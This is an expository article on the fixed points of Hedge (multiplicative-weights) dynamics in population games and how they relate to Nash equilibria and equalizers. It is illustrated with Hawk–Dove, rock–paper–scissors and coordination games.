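# Fixed points of multiplicative-weights (Hedge) dynamics in population games, and how they relate to Nash equilibria and evolutionarily stable states

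## What are population games, Hedge and Nash equilibrium?

In a population game, the payoff of each strategy depends on how the members of one or more large populations divide themselves among the available strategies. Hedge is a learning rule for such games. After every round, it multiplies each strategy's share by a factor that grows with the strategy's payoff in that round, then rescales the shares to their former total. Hedge is a multiplicative-weights method, a type of method that computer scientists use for prediction and optimisation. It is closely related to the replicator equation, the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory.

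When every population in a game follows Hedge, each state of the populations determines the next one, so the game becomes a dynamical system. A state is a fixed point, meaning that it stays unchanged, exactly when, within each population, all strategies in use earn the same payoff. Every Nash equilibrium (a state in which nobody could gain by switching strategy) is a fixed point, but some fixed points are not Nash equilibria. Much of the theory concerns how these two sets differ and which fixed points the dynamics reach.

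### Population games

Commuters choosing a route to work are a typical case. How long a trip takes depends on the route and on how the other drivers are distributed over the network. A single driver has no noticeable effect, and only the number of cars on a road matters, not who is driving them. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, starts from this example and adds the restriction that there are finitely many populations, each of whose members have the same strategies and the same payoff function. Commuters from two towns who share a bridge would form two populations.

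Formally, the game has populations $i = 1, \dots, n$. Population $i$ has a mass $\omega_i > 0$, which is its size, and a finite set $S_i$ of pure strategies. Write $X^i_j \ge 0$ for the share of population $i$ that uses strategy $j$, measured so that the shares add up to the mass:

$$\sum_{j \in S_i} X^i_j = \omega_i .$$

The state $X$ is the list of these numbers for all populations. The possible distributions of a single population form a simplex (a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three), and the set $\mathbb{X}$ of all states is the product of these simplexes. In each population, the support of a state is the set of strategies with a positive share.

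The last component of a population game is the payoff field $F$, a continuous function that gives the payoff $F^i_j(X)$ of each strategy $j$ in each population $i$ at state $X$. Each payoff may depend on the whole state, including the shares in the agent's own population. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) still uses these same components.

The simplest way to get a payoff field is to let agents meet in random pairs and play an ordinary two-player game. One such game is Hawk–Dove, the running example, in which two animals contest a resource worth 2. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk.

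| Payoff to the row strategy | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

In a single population of mass 1 with a share $h$ of hawks, an agent meets a hawk with probability $h$. The expected payoffs are therefore

$$F_H = -h + 2(1-h) = 2 - 3h, \qquad F_D = 1 - h .$$

Hawks do well while they are rare and badly once they are common. Payoffs here are linear in the state, as they always are with random pairing. The general definition also allows nonlinear payoffs, which are useful for modeling traffic, where a road's delay hardly changes until the road fills up and then rises steeply.

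The mathematics of large populations also covers games among finitely many players, as Avramopoulos (2014) points out in *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games*. Each player $i$ is treated as a population of mass 1, and $X^i_j$ is the probability that the player chooses strategy $j$. The vector $X^i$ is then a mixed strategy, and $F^i_j(X)$ is the expected payoff of the pure strategy $j$ against the other players' mixed strategies. Unlike in a general population game, player $i$'s payoffs do not depend on $X^i$, because players do not play against themselves. *Finite composite games* (2015) calls such games "games with external interaction". In two-player Hawk–Dove, for example, if player 2 plays hawk with probability $y$, player 1 earns $2 - 3y$ from playing hawk and $1 - y$ from playing dove, whatever player 1's own probabilities are.

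The state of a single population can also be read in two ways. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, observed that a state with 25% hawks can mean that a quarter of the animals always fight, or that the animals randomise and fight a quarter of the time on average. Their equations are the same either way.

### Nash equilibrium

A state $X^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if no member of any population could earn more by switching strategy while everyone else stays put. In terms of the support, for every population $i$ and all strategies $j, k \in S_i$:

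$$X^{*i}_j > 0 \ \Longrightarrow\ F^i_j(X^*) \ge F^i_k(X^*) .$$

Two strategies that are both in use must earn the same payoff, because the condition gives an inequality in each direction. For an unused strategy, the condition only requires that it would not earn more than a strategy in use. In the traffic literature, such a state is called a Wardrop equilibrium.

The other definition is a single inequality, of the type that mathematicians call a variational inequality:

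$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X^*) \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for all } X \in \mathbb{X} .$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and summing over all strategies and populations. So $X \cdot F(X^*)$ is the total payoff the populations would get if they were distributed as in $X$ but received the payoffs at $X^*$. The inequality means that no redistribution raises this total.

The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose first that the support condition holds, and let $M_i$ be the highest payoff available to population $i$ at $X^*$. All of the population's mass is on strategies that earn $M_i$, so its total payoff is $\omega_i M_i$. At these payoffs, any other distribution of the same mass would earn at most $\omega_i M_i$, because no strategy pays more than $M_i$. Summing over populations gives the variational inequality.

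For the converse, suppose that the support condition fails. Then some population $i$ has a strategy $j$ in use and another strategy $k$ with $F^i_k(X^*) > F^i_j(X^*)$. Move a small amount $\varepsilon$ of mass from $j$ to $k$, no more than $j$ has, and change nothing else. The result is a legitimate state $X$, and

$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X^*) = \varepsilon\,\bigl(F^i_j(X^*) - F^i_k(X^*)\bigr) < 0 ,$$

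which contradicts the variational inequality. The argument changes only one population at a time, so it makes no difference whether one requires the inequality for each population separately or only for the sum. *Finite composite games* credits these equivalences to Smith and Dafermos, who worked on traffic equilibria.

In Hawk–Dove, hawks and doves earn the same when $2 - 3h = 1 - h$, which gives $h = 1/2$ and a payoff of 1/2 for both. At these payoffs, every redistribution of the population gives the same total, so the variational inequality holds with equality for every $X$. An all-dove population violates the inequality. Doves earn 1 and a hawk would earn 2, so choosing the all-hawk state for $X$ makes the left-hand side $1 - 2 = -1$. An all-hawk population also violates it, since hawks earn −1 and a dove would earn 0. The even split is the only equilibrium of the single-population game.

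That calculation for the all-dove state used a hawk payoff of 2, although a population that switched entirely to hawks would earn −1 per head. It used the current payoff because Nash equilibrium concerns whether one negligible agent, who takes the current payoffs as given, would gain by switching. Evolutionary stability is a different requirement, which evaluates the payoffs at the nearby state $X$. With finitely many players, a lone deviator faces the same payoff field before and after deviating, because a player's own mixed strategy does not enter that player's payoff field. The inequality for each player is then the textbook definition of Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

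Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium. Sandholm proves this using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and the proof requires only that $F$ be continuous. But the existence of an equilibrium is not evidence that agents will find it. Sandholm finds it especially doubtful that agents know the game and correctly predict each other's behaviour when there are very many of them, so he turns to rules for how agents adjust their behaviour.

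### The Hedge update

Hedge came out of a prediction problem. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, whose first versions date from 1989, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) considered a learner who makes a series of yes-or-no predictions by consulting a pool of predictors, without knowing which are reliable. Each predictor starts with weight 1, and the learner chooses the answer with the larger total weight. When the learner is wrong, it multiplies the weight of every predictor that was also wrong by a fixed number $\beta < 1$. With $\beta = 0$, one such error eliminates a predictor permanently. A positive $\beta$ only reduces the predictor's weight, which helps when even the best predictor sometimes errs.

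Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, replaced right and wrong with losses of any size between 0 and 1. In their example, a gambler who keeps losing at the races divides a fixed stake among friends who bet on his behalf, giving more to those who have done well. After each race, he multiplies each friend's weight by $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that friend's loss, and divides the next stake in proportion to the weights. They named this algorithm Hedge. It guarantees that the gambler's average loss per race approaches that of the friend with the lowest total loss, even if an adversary picks the losses.

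To apply the rule to games, write $\beta = e^{-\alpha}$ and treat a payoff as a negative loss. The factor $\beta^{\ell}$ becomes $\exp(\alpha \times \text{payoff})$, and the update for population $i$ is

$$\hat X^i_j \;=\; \omega_i\,\frac{X^i_j \,\exp\{\alpha F^i_j(X)\}}{\sum_{k \in S_i} X^i_k \,\exp\{\alpha F^i_k(X)\}} .$$

Here $\hat X$ is the next state and $\alpha > 0$ is the learning rate, or step size. The denominator rescales the shares so that they again sum to $\omega_i$. Avramopoulos states this multi-population form, using costs rather than payoffs, and assumes that all populations compute their new shares at once from the same old state $X$.

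Freund and Schapire's gambler faces arbitrary losses, whereas here the payoffs come from a game in which every population uses Hedge. The guarantee still holds for each population, but it concerns averages over time and does not determine where the state goes.

Dividing the formula for one strategy by the formula for another removes the denominator:

$$\frac{\hat X^i_j}{\hat X^i_k} = \frac{X^i_j}{X^i_k}\,\exp\bigl\{\alpha\,(F^i_j(X) - F^i_k(X))\bigr\} .$$

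So only payoff differences affect the update. Adding the same constant to every payoff in a population changes nothing, while doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$. A learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the units of the payoffs. The update also never changes the support, since positive shares stay positive and zero shares stay zero.

In Hawk–Dove with 25% hawks and $\alpha = 1$, hawks earn $2 - 0.75 = 1.25$ and doves earn $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The update multiplies the ratio of hawks to doves by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.649$, raising it from $1/3$ to about 0.55. The new share of hawks is about 35.5%.

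When the members of each of two populations meet only members of the other, each population's update depends on the other's current share of hawks. Suppose that population 1 has 25% hawks and population 2 has 60%. Members of population 1 face many hawks, so doves there earn 0.4 and hawks 0.2, and the share of hawks falls to 21.4%. Members of population 2 face few hawks, so hawks there earn 1.25 and doves 0.75, and the share of hawks rises to 71.2%. If population 2 updated after population 1, its share of hawks would rise to 72.6% instead. Updating in turn is also a possible model, but the formula above and the results in this reference assume simultaneous updates.

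Such a model can describe either a single player or a population. A single player using Hedge keeps track of the probabilities. For a population, *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism in which all members observe the same information about past states and each then draws a strategy at random from the distribution that the rule prescribes. In a very large population, the share of members playing each strategy matches its probability, so no one has to coordinate their choices.

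They also place Hedge in a larger class of rules that respond to accumulated payoffs. If one applies the update $T$ times, the factors multiply and the exponents add, so that strategy $j$ ends up with a share proportional to its initial share times $\exp(\alpha \times \text{its total payoff so far})$. From an even start, this is the distribution $x$ that maximises

$$\alpha \sum_j x_j \times (\text{total payoff of } j) \;-\; \sum_j x_j \log x_j .$$

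Maximizing the first term alone would put all the weight on the strategy with the best record. The second term, the entropy of the distribution, is larger when the weight is more spread out, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The rule has many names. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026), which applies it to a continuum of agents in a two-strategy congestion game, calls it "multiplicative weights update" and lists Hedge and normalised exponentiated gradient as synonyms. Other authors call it "exponential weights".

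### The linear update and the replicator equation

Biologists had arrived at nearly the same rule two decades earlier. Taylor and Jonker wanted a theory of motion to go with the evolutionarily stable strategy, which Maynard Smith and Price had introduced in 1973 without any account of how a population would get there. They assumed that offspring use their parent's strategy and that the payoff of a strategy is the growth rate of the group that uses it. If such a group has $N_j$ members and grows at rate $F_j$, its share of the whole grows at the rate by which $F_j$ exceeds the average growth rate. For several populations this gives the replicator equation:

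$$\dot X^i_j = X^i_j\,\bigl(F^i_j(X) - \bar F^i(X)\bigr), \qquad \bar F^i(X) = \frac{1}{\omega_i}\sum_{k \in S_i} X^i_k F^i_k(X) .$$

For species with separate generations they used a difference equation, in which each individual adds $F_j$ individuals per generation. With a learning rate in front of the payoffs it becomes the linear update:

$$\hat X^i_j = X^i_j\,\frac{1 + \alpha F^i_j(X)}{1 + \alpha \bar F^i(X)} .$$

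Taylor and Jonker's version has $\alpha = 1$. According to *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (Avramopoulos, 2016), this version is usually called the discrete-time replicator dynamic, and Thomas and Pohley later studied it in 1982 and Nachbar in 1990. It also appears in computer science. Freund and Schapire's analysis of Hedge allows other factors in place of $\beta^{\ell}$, the largest of which is the linear factor $1 - (1-\beta)\ell$.

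A first-order expansion connects the three. For small $\alpha$, $\exp\{\alpha F^i_j\} = 1 + \alpha F^i_j + O(\alpha^2)$, where $O(\alpha^2)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\alpha^2$. Inserting this into Hedge gives

$$\frac{\hat X^i_j}{X^i_j} = \frac{1 + \alpha F^i_j + O(\alpha^2)}{1 + \alpha \bar F^i + O(\alpha^2)} = 1 + \alpha\,(F^i_j - \bar F^i) + O(\alpha^2) .$$

The linear update is the same fraction without the corrections in the numerator and denominator, so it has the same expansion up to first order. In both cases the change per unit of step size, $(\hat X^i_j - X^i_j)/\alpha$, tends to the right-hand side of the replicator equation, $X^i_j(F^i_j - \bar F^i)$, as $\alpha$ goes to zero. If each update counts as time $\alpha$, both rules approximate the continuous motion described by that equation when $\alpha$ is small.

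Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, carry out this expansion and add a third discrete rule, from economics. Agents occasionally compare themselves with a randomly chosen member of their population and, if the other is earning more, copy that member's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The shares then take a straight step along the replicator equation, with no correction at all. From 25% hawks, one step of each rule leads to these shares of hawks:

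| Learning rate | Hedge | Linear update | Imitation (straight step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.47% | 30.00% | 34.38% |
| 0.1 | 25.949% | 25.862% | 25.938% |
| 0.01 | 25.0939% | 25.0929% | 25.0938% |

Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the steps about ten times smaller, but it shrinks the gap between Hedge and the linear update more than ninetyfold. Carrying the expansion one order further shows that, to leading order, the gap is $\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2} X^i_j$ times the difference between the squared payoff of strategy $j$ and the average squared payoff in the population.

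Unlike Hedge, the linear update needs $1 + \alpha F^i_j$ to be positive, or shares could turn negative. In Hawk–Dove at $\alpha = 1$, for example, the payoff in the all-hawk state is −1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. In Taylor and Jonker's terms, a growth rate of −1 means dying without offspring, so there is no next generation to compute shares for.

Adding a constant $c$ to every payoff leaves the replicator equation and Hedge unchanged, but it changes the linear update's learning rate from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/(1+\alpha c)$, which is smaller when $c$ is positive. A high background level of reproduction, the same for all strategies, therefore works like a low learning rate. Taylor and Jonker remarked that their difference equation follows the continuous motion more closely when average fitness is higher. Hedge follows it more closely only when $\alpha$ or the payoff differences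 are smaller. At large learning rates, the second-order terms can make the two rules behave very differently. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved that in a two-strategy congestion game, the linear update still converges while Hedge can become chaotic.

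## Which states does the Hedge update leave unchanged?

Hedge and the linear update can behave very differently at large learning rates, but they have the same fixed points, and the learning rate has no influence on which states these are. One theorem describes them for any number of populations:

> A state $X$ is a fixed point of Hedge if and only if, within each population, all strategies in the support earn the same payoff.

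We call such a state an equal-payoff state. Two populations may earn different payoffs, and an unused strategy may have a higher or lower payoff than the ones in use.

### The proof

Suppose first that $X$ is an equal-payoff state, and let $c_i$ be the payoff of the strategies in use in population $i$. The unused strategies contribute nothing to the sum in the denominator of the update, so that sum equals $\omega_i e^{\alpha c_i}$. For every strategy in use,

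$$\hat X^i_j \;=\; \omega_i\,\frac{X^i_j\, e^{\alpha c_i}}{\omega_i\, e^{\alpha c_i}} \;=\; X^i_j .$$

Unused strategies stay at zero, so no share changes.

Now suppose that $X$ is a fixed point, and take any strategy $j$ in use in population $i$. Its share satisfies $\hat X^i_j = X^i_j$. Because $X^i_j$ is positive, we can divide both sides by it and rearrange:

$$e^{\alpha F^i_j(X)} \;=\; \sum_{k \in S_i} \frac{X^i_k}{\omega_i}\; e^{\alpha F^i_k(X)} .$$

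The right-hand side is the average of the factors $e^{\alpha F^i_k(X)}$ over the members of the population. It does not depend on $j$, so $e^{\alpha F^i_j(X)}$ is the same for every strategy in use. Since the exponential function is one-to-one and $\alpha$ is not zero, all strategies in use have the same payoff.

The division works only for strategies in use. For an unused strategy, the equation $\hat X^i_j = X^i_j$ is $0 = 0$ whatever the strategy would earn, so the theorem puts no condition on its payoff. The proof does not use the continuity of $F$, and it treats one population at a time, even though the payoffs in each may depend on the whole state. *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (Avramopoulos, 2016) gives essentially this argument for a single population with linear payoffs.

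In single-population Hawk–Dove, hawks and doves earn the same payoff only at the even split, so it is the only fixed point with both strategies in use. A state with only one strategy in use is always fixed, so the all-dove and all-hawk states are also fixed points.

### A gap in an earlier proof

The theorem for several populations goes back at least to the 2014 paper on monotropic games, in which Avramopoulos stated it in terms of costs. For the second half, that paper and Avramopoulos's 2016 paper on evolutionary stability take a longer route. They fix one strategy $j$ in use, write out $\hat X^i_j = X^i_j$, and rearrange it into

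$$0 \;=\; \sum_{k \ne j} X^i_k \,\Bigl(\exp\bigl\{\alpha\,(F^i_k(X) - F^i_j(X))\bigr\} - 1\Bigr) .$$

This equation is correct, but it doesn't imply the conclusion drawn from it in both papers, that every term with $X^i_k > 0$ is zero and so every strategy in use earns the same as $j$. The sum can also be zero because positive and negative terms cancel.

Here is a case where they do. Take one population of mass 1 with three strategies, each with a share of 1/3, and let $\alpha = 1$. Suppose that at this state the strategies earn $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and $0$. Hedge then multiplies their shares by 3, 2 and 1 before rescaling, and the new state is $(1/2, 1/3, 1/6)$. With the second strategy as $j$, the sum is

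$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac32 - 1\right) + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12 - 1\right) = 0 ,$$

although all three payoffs differ. What the equation for a single $j$ establishes is that the share of $j$ stands still, and here it does, while the first strategy gains exactly what the third one loses.

Choosing $j$ to be a strategy with the lowest payoff among those in use repairs the proof. Then $F^i_k(X) - F^i_j(X) \ge 0$ for every other strategy $k$ in use, so no term of the sum is negative, and the sum is zero only if every term is zero. In the example, taking the third strategy as $j$ gives a sum of $\tfrac13(3-1) + \tfrac13(2-1) = 1$, so the terms no longer cancel. A strategy with the highest payoff would also work, since then no term is positive. The papers' theorem is therefore correct, and their proof only needs a phrase specifying this choice of $j$. The short proof avoids the problem because it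 compares the equations for all strategies in use instead of relying on one equation.

### The same fixed points under other rules

For the linear update, $\hat X^i_j = X^i_j$ with a positive share gives $1 + \alpha F^i_j(X) = 1 + \alpha \bar F^i(X)$, so every strategy in use earns the population's average payoff. They then all earn the same. Conversely, if all strategies in use earn the same, that common payoff is the average, and the update multiplies each share by 1. The replicator equation is at rest when $X^i_j\,(F^i_j(X) - \bar F^i(X)) = 0$ for every strategy, which again means that each strategy is either unused or earns the average. All three rules thus have the equal-payoff states as their fixed points. (For the linear update, this assumes as before that $1 + \alpha F^i_j$ is positive.)

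The dynamics differ in when a single share stays constant. Under the linear update and the replicator equation, a positive share stays constant when its strategy earns exactly the average payoff. Under Hedge, it stays constant when $\exp\{\alpha F^i_j\}$ equals the average exponential. Because the exponential function is convex, this requires an above-average payoff whenever payoffs differ. In the three-strategy example, the second strategy earns 0.69 against an average of 0.60. Hedge keeps its share at 33.3%, while the linear update raises it to 35.3%. The two conditions coincide only when all shares stay constant at once.

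Nothing in the short proof depends on the exponential function in particular. Replace $\exp\{\alpha F\}$ by $w(F)$, where $w$ is any positive function that takes different values at different payoffs, and every step goes through. Sandholm describes a form of imitation that produces such rules when $w$ is increasing. An agent who is reconsidering draws members of the population at random until one seems worth copying, and is more likely to accept a member whose payoff is high. The agent ends up with strategy $j$ with probability proportional to $X_j\,w(F_j)$. If $w$ is exponential and all agents revise at the same moment, the new state is the Hedge update. If they revise at random moments instead, a large population of mass 1 follows the differential equation

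$$\dot X_j \;=\; \frac{X_j \exp\{\alpha F_j(X)\}}{\sum_k X_k \exp\{\alpha F_k(X)\}} - X_j ,$$

which Björnerstedt and Weibull introduced as the imitative logit dynamic. Its right-hand side is the Hedge update minus the current state, so it is at rest exactly where Hedge is.

A still more general result, in Sandholm's (2013) *Technical supplement to “Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics”*, covers continuous-time imitation rules under which unused strategies stay unused and the percentage growth rates of the strategies in use have the same order as their payoffs. These rules leave a state unchanged exactly when all strategies in use earn the same payoff. At a state of rest, all these growth rates are zero, so the payoffs are equal. Conversely, equal payoffs imply equal growth rates, which must be zero because the population's total mass is constant.

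Sandholm calls these equal-payoff states restricted equilibria. A state $X$ is a restricted equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game that contains only the strategies in use at $X$. Every strategy in that game is in use, so nobody can gain by switching within it exactly when all of its strategies earn the same payoff. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) finds the same states for games with several players, under versions of the replicator equation that involve second and higher derivatives.

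### What can change without moving the fixed points

Since $\alpha$ does not appear in the condition for an equal-payoff state, Hedge has the same fixed points at every positive learning rate. The rate may even differ between populations, rounds or states, because the proof applies to one population at one state and requires only that $\alpha$ is non-zero there. Avramopoulos, for example, lets the learning rate depend on the state. The theorem does not extend to learning rates that differ between strategies within a population, because the condition would then be that $\alpha_j F_j$ is the same for all strategies in use. If hawks in Hawk–Dove had twice the learning rate of doves, the mixed fixed point would satisfy $2(2 - 3h) = 1 - h$ and would move from 50% hawks to 60%.

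Adding the same amount to every payoff in a population leaves the fixed points unchanged, even if the amount varies with the state, because it preserves all equalities between the payoffs. In a traffic game, for example, drivers from one town might all pay the same toll on every route. This toll does not change the fixed points, even if it rises with the total congestion on the network, but a toll on a single route generally does. Uniform shifts also preserve Nash equilibria, which is convenient when a method needs payoffs of a particular sign. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) adds constants for that purpose before converting a two-player game into a symmetric one.

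Reversing the sign of every payoff preserves all fixed points but not necessarily Nash equilibria. If the strategies in use all earn $c$, they all earn $-c$ after the reversal, so the state is still a fixed point. In the replicator equation, the reversal also runs the motion backwards in time, which leaves states at rest unchanged. For Hedge, the reversal is equivalent to using a negative learning rate, and the proof holds for any nonzero $\alpha$. Avramopoulos calls this invariance "the virtue of vice versa".

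Reversing the signs of the payoffs generally changes which states are Nash equilibria, because a loss from switching becomes a gain. In Hawk–Dove with reversed signs, hawks earn $3h - 2$ and doves earn $h - 1$. The fixed points are still at $h = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$, but all three are now equilibria, whereas only the even split was one in the original game. Among doves alone, a dove earns −1 and a hawk would earn −2, while among hawks alone, a hawk earns 1 and a dove would earn 0. The theorem can therefore give the same fixed points for a game in which rare strategies do well and one in which common strategies do well.

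The theorem also makes it trivial to prove that fixed points exist. In a pure state, each population has all its mass on one strategy, so there are no two payoffs to compare and the condition holds automatically. A game in which the populations have $m_1, \dots, m_n$ strategies therefore has at least $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ fixed points. Proving that a Nash equilibrium exists requires continuous payoffs and Kakutani's theorem, but these fixed points exist for any payoff function, even one that gives everyone in the pure state a very low payoff. Pure states are fixed because the update works like imitation, and if all commuters take the same road, nobody can copy a driver who takes another one.

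### Listing the fixed points

When payoffs are linear, one can find every fixed point by going through the possible supports. Take a single population of mass 1 with payoffs $F(X) = AX$, where $A$ is the payoff matrix. For a support $T$ with $t$ strategies, the unknowns are their shares and the common payoff $c$:

$$\sum_{k \in T} A_{jk} X_k = c \quad \text{for each } j \in T, \qquad \sum_{k \in T} X_k = 1 .$$

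These are $t + 1$ linear equations in $t + 1$ unknowns. A solution counts only if all its shares are positive. A solution with a zero share belongs to a smaller support, and one with a negative share is not a state.

In standard rock–paper–scissors, a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are the shares of the three strategies, the payoffs are

$$F_R = s - p, \qquad F_P = r - s, \qquad F_S = p - r .$$

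The three states that use a single strategy are the corners, and all three are fixed points. If only rock and paper are in use, then $s = 0$ and equal payoffs would require $-p = r$, which is impossible when both shares are positive. The other two pairs fail in the same way, since one strategy in each pair beats the other. If all three strategies are in use, their payoffs sum to zero, so equal payoffs must each be zero, which gives $r = p = s = 1/3$. The game therefore has four fixed points, the three corners and the centre.

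No mixture of only rock and paper is a fixed point. In any such mixture, $F_P - F_R = r + p = 1$, so each Hedge update multiplies the ratio of paper to rock by $e^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and 1% paper at the start, paper makes up about 60% of the population after five rounds.

Three strategies allow for more fixed points than that. In a coordination game that Sandholm uses as an example, two agents who choose the same strategy each earn 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether it is the first, second or third strategy, and agents who choose different strategies earn nothing. The payoffs are $X_1$, $2X_2$ and $3X_3$, and every support has a fixed point:

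| Strategies in use | Rock–paper–scissors | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| One only | each corner | each corner |
| First and second | none | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
| First and third | none | (3/4, 0, 1/4) |
| Second and third | none | (0, 3/5, 2/5) |
| All three | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) |

All seven fixed points of the coordination game are Nash equilibria. Reversing the signs of the payoffs leaves all seven fixed, but only the one that uses all three strategies is still a Nash equilibrium.

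A linear game with three strategies can have up to seven isolated fixed points, at most one for each support. If two different fixed points $X$ and $Y$ have the same support, every state on the line segment between them solves the same linear equations and has positive shares on that support. Those states are therefore fixed too, so neither $X$ nor $Y$ is isolated. *On the tractability of Nash equilibrium* (2023) uses this fact to show that a certain class of games has finitely many fixed points. With $m$ strategies there are $2^m - 1$ supports, so a game with finitely many fixed points has at most that many. The number of supports to check grows fast, from 1,023 for ten strategies to 1,048,575 for twenty.

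The other possibility is a continuum of fixed points. Split the doves in Hawk–Dove into grey doves and white doves that behave identically, and write a state as the shares of hawks, grey doves and white doves. Hawks still earn $2 - 3h$, and doves of either colour earn $1 - h$. Since the two colours always earn the same, every state without hawks is fixed, whatever the mix of colours. So is every state with 50% hawks. The set of fixed points consists of one isolated corner, at which everyone is a hawk, and two line segments:

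$$(0,\; g,\; 1 - g) \ \text{ for } 0 \le g \le 1, \qquad \left(\tfrac12,\; g,\; \tfrac12 - g\right) \ \text{ for } 0 \le g \le \tfrac12 .$$

Hedge changes the ratio between two strategies only when their payoffs differ, so it never changes the ratio of grey to white doves. If the population settles at 50% hawks, its position on the second segment depends only on the ratio it started with. If every strategy in a game always earns the same payoff, every state is fixed.

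With several populations, one chooses a support for each. The equations remain linear as long as each payoff is linear in the state, as it is when agents meet in pairs. In two-population Hawk–Dove, where each animal meets only members of the other population, hawks and doves in one population earn the same only if half of the other population are hawks. So if one population is mixed, the other must be too. The five fixed points are the four pure states and the state in which both populations are half hawks.

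When three players meet at once, the payoffs contain products of shares, and the equations become polynomial. A congestion game can have any continuous delay functions. The method still works in principle, but a single support can contain several isolated fixed points. For example, if the payoff difference between two strategies is $(x - \tfrac14)(x - \tfrac34)$, where $x$ is the share of the first, there are mixed fixed points at 25% and 75%. Two parallel roads whose delays rise strictly with traffic can have equal delays at no more than one split, because moving drivers from one road to the other lengthens one delay and shortens the other.

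### Equalizers

Some fixed points satisfy a stronger condition, under which every strategy of a population earns the same payoff, whether or not anyone uses it. Avramopoulos calls such a state an equalizer and defines it, for a single population with payoff matrix $C$, by the equation

$$(X^* - X)\cdot C X^* = 0 \quad \text{for all } X \in \mathbb{X} .$$

Every equalizer satisfies the variational inequality for Nash equilibrium with equality, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The same definition works for several populations and nonlinear payoffs, with $F(X^*)$ in place of $CX^*$.

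A fixed point with every strategy in use is always an equalizer, since there are no unused strategies to check. The centre of rock–paper–scissors and the even split in Hawk–Dove are examples. But an equalizer can also have unused strategies. With grey and white doves, the state with 50% hawks, 50% grey doves and no white doves is an equalizer, because a white dove would earn the same 1/2 as everyone else. Avramopoulos notes that if all entries in one column of the payoff matrix are equal, the pure state in which everyone plays the corresponding strategy is also an equalizer. In Hawk–Dove this would happen if a hawk won only 1 from a dove instead of 2, because both entries in the dove column would then be 1 and hawks and doves would earn the same in a population of doves.

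Finding an equalizer of a linear game is easier than listing all fixed points, because it does not require checking each support separately. One can solve a single linear program that requires all entries of $CX$ to be equal, the shares to sum to 1 and no share to be negative. The strategies in use are those with positive shares in the solution. A game has no equalizer if one strategy always earns more than another, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma, because no state makes their payoffs equal.

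Every fixed point is, however, an equalizer of the smaller game that remains after one deletes its unused strategies. The three kinds of state are therefore nested:

$$\text{equalizers} \;\subseteq\; \text{Nash equilibria} \;\subseteq\; \text{fixed points} .$$

Reversing the signs of all payoffs preserves the set of fixed points and the set of equalizers but generally changes the set of Nash equilibria. The equalizers are exactly the states that are Nash equilibria both before and after the reversal. At such a state, an unused strategy's payoff can be neither higher nor lower than that of the strategies in use, so it must be the same.

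## Which of these fixed points are Nash equilibria?

At a fixed point, the strategies in use already earn the same payoff, so only an unused strategy can keep the state from being a Nash equilibrium. Let $c_i$ be the common payoff of the strategies in use in population $i$. A fixed point $X$ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when, in every population,

$$F^i_k(X) \le c_i \quad \text{for every unused strategy } k .$$

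A fixed point with every strategy in use automatically passes this test. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026) note in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* that such an equilibrium is never strict in a single population with linear payoffs. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who switched strategies would earn less, so each population must use only one strategy.

Any other fixed point is still a restricted equilibrium. It fails to be a Nash equilibrium of the full game exactly when, in at least one population $i$, an unused strategy would earn more than $c_i$.

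At the rock corner of rock–paper–scissors, for example, rock earns 0 and scissors would earn −1, but paper would earn 1, so the corner is not a Nash equilibrium. With grey and white doves, every state on the segment of fixed points with 50% hawks is a Nash equilibrium, but no state on the segment without hawks is one, because a hawk among doves would earn 2 instead of 1.

### The fixed points of Hawk–Dove

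Of the three fixed points of a single population, only the even split is a Nash equilibrium. In each of the two pure states, the unused strategy would earn 1 more than the one everyone plays.

The same two comparisons identify the Nash equilibria of any two-strategy game with linear payoffs, as long as neither comparison is a tie. If each strategy would earn more than the other when nobody uses it, as in Hawk–Dove, only the mixture is a Nash equilibrium. If each would earn less, as in a coordination game, the mixture and both pure states are Nash equilibria. If one would earn more and the other less, there is no mixed fixed point, and the only equilibrium is everyone using the better strategy. Chen and colleagues count four types of game rather than three because either strategy can be the better one in this last case.

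When hawks and doves in each of two populations meet only members of the other, there are five fixed points. In each cell with two payoffs, the first belongs to population 1:

| Hawks in populations 1 and 2 | Payoffs of strategies in use | Payoffs of missing strategies | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | no |
| 100% and 100% | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | no |
| 100% and 0% | 2 and 0 | 1 and −1 | yes, strict |
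| 0% and 100% | 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 | yes, strict |
| 50% and 50% | ½ and ½ | none missing | yes, mixed |

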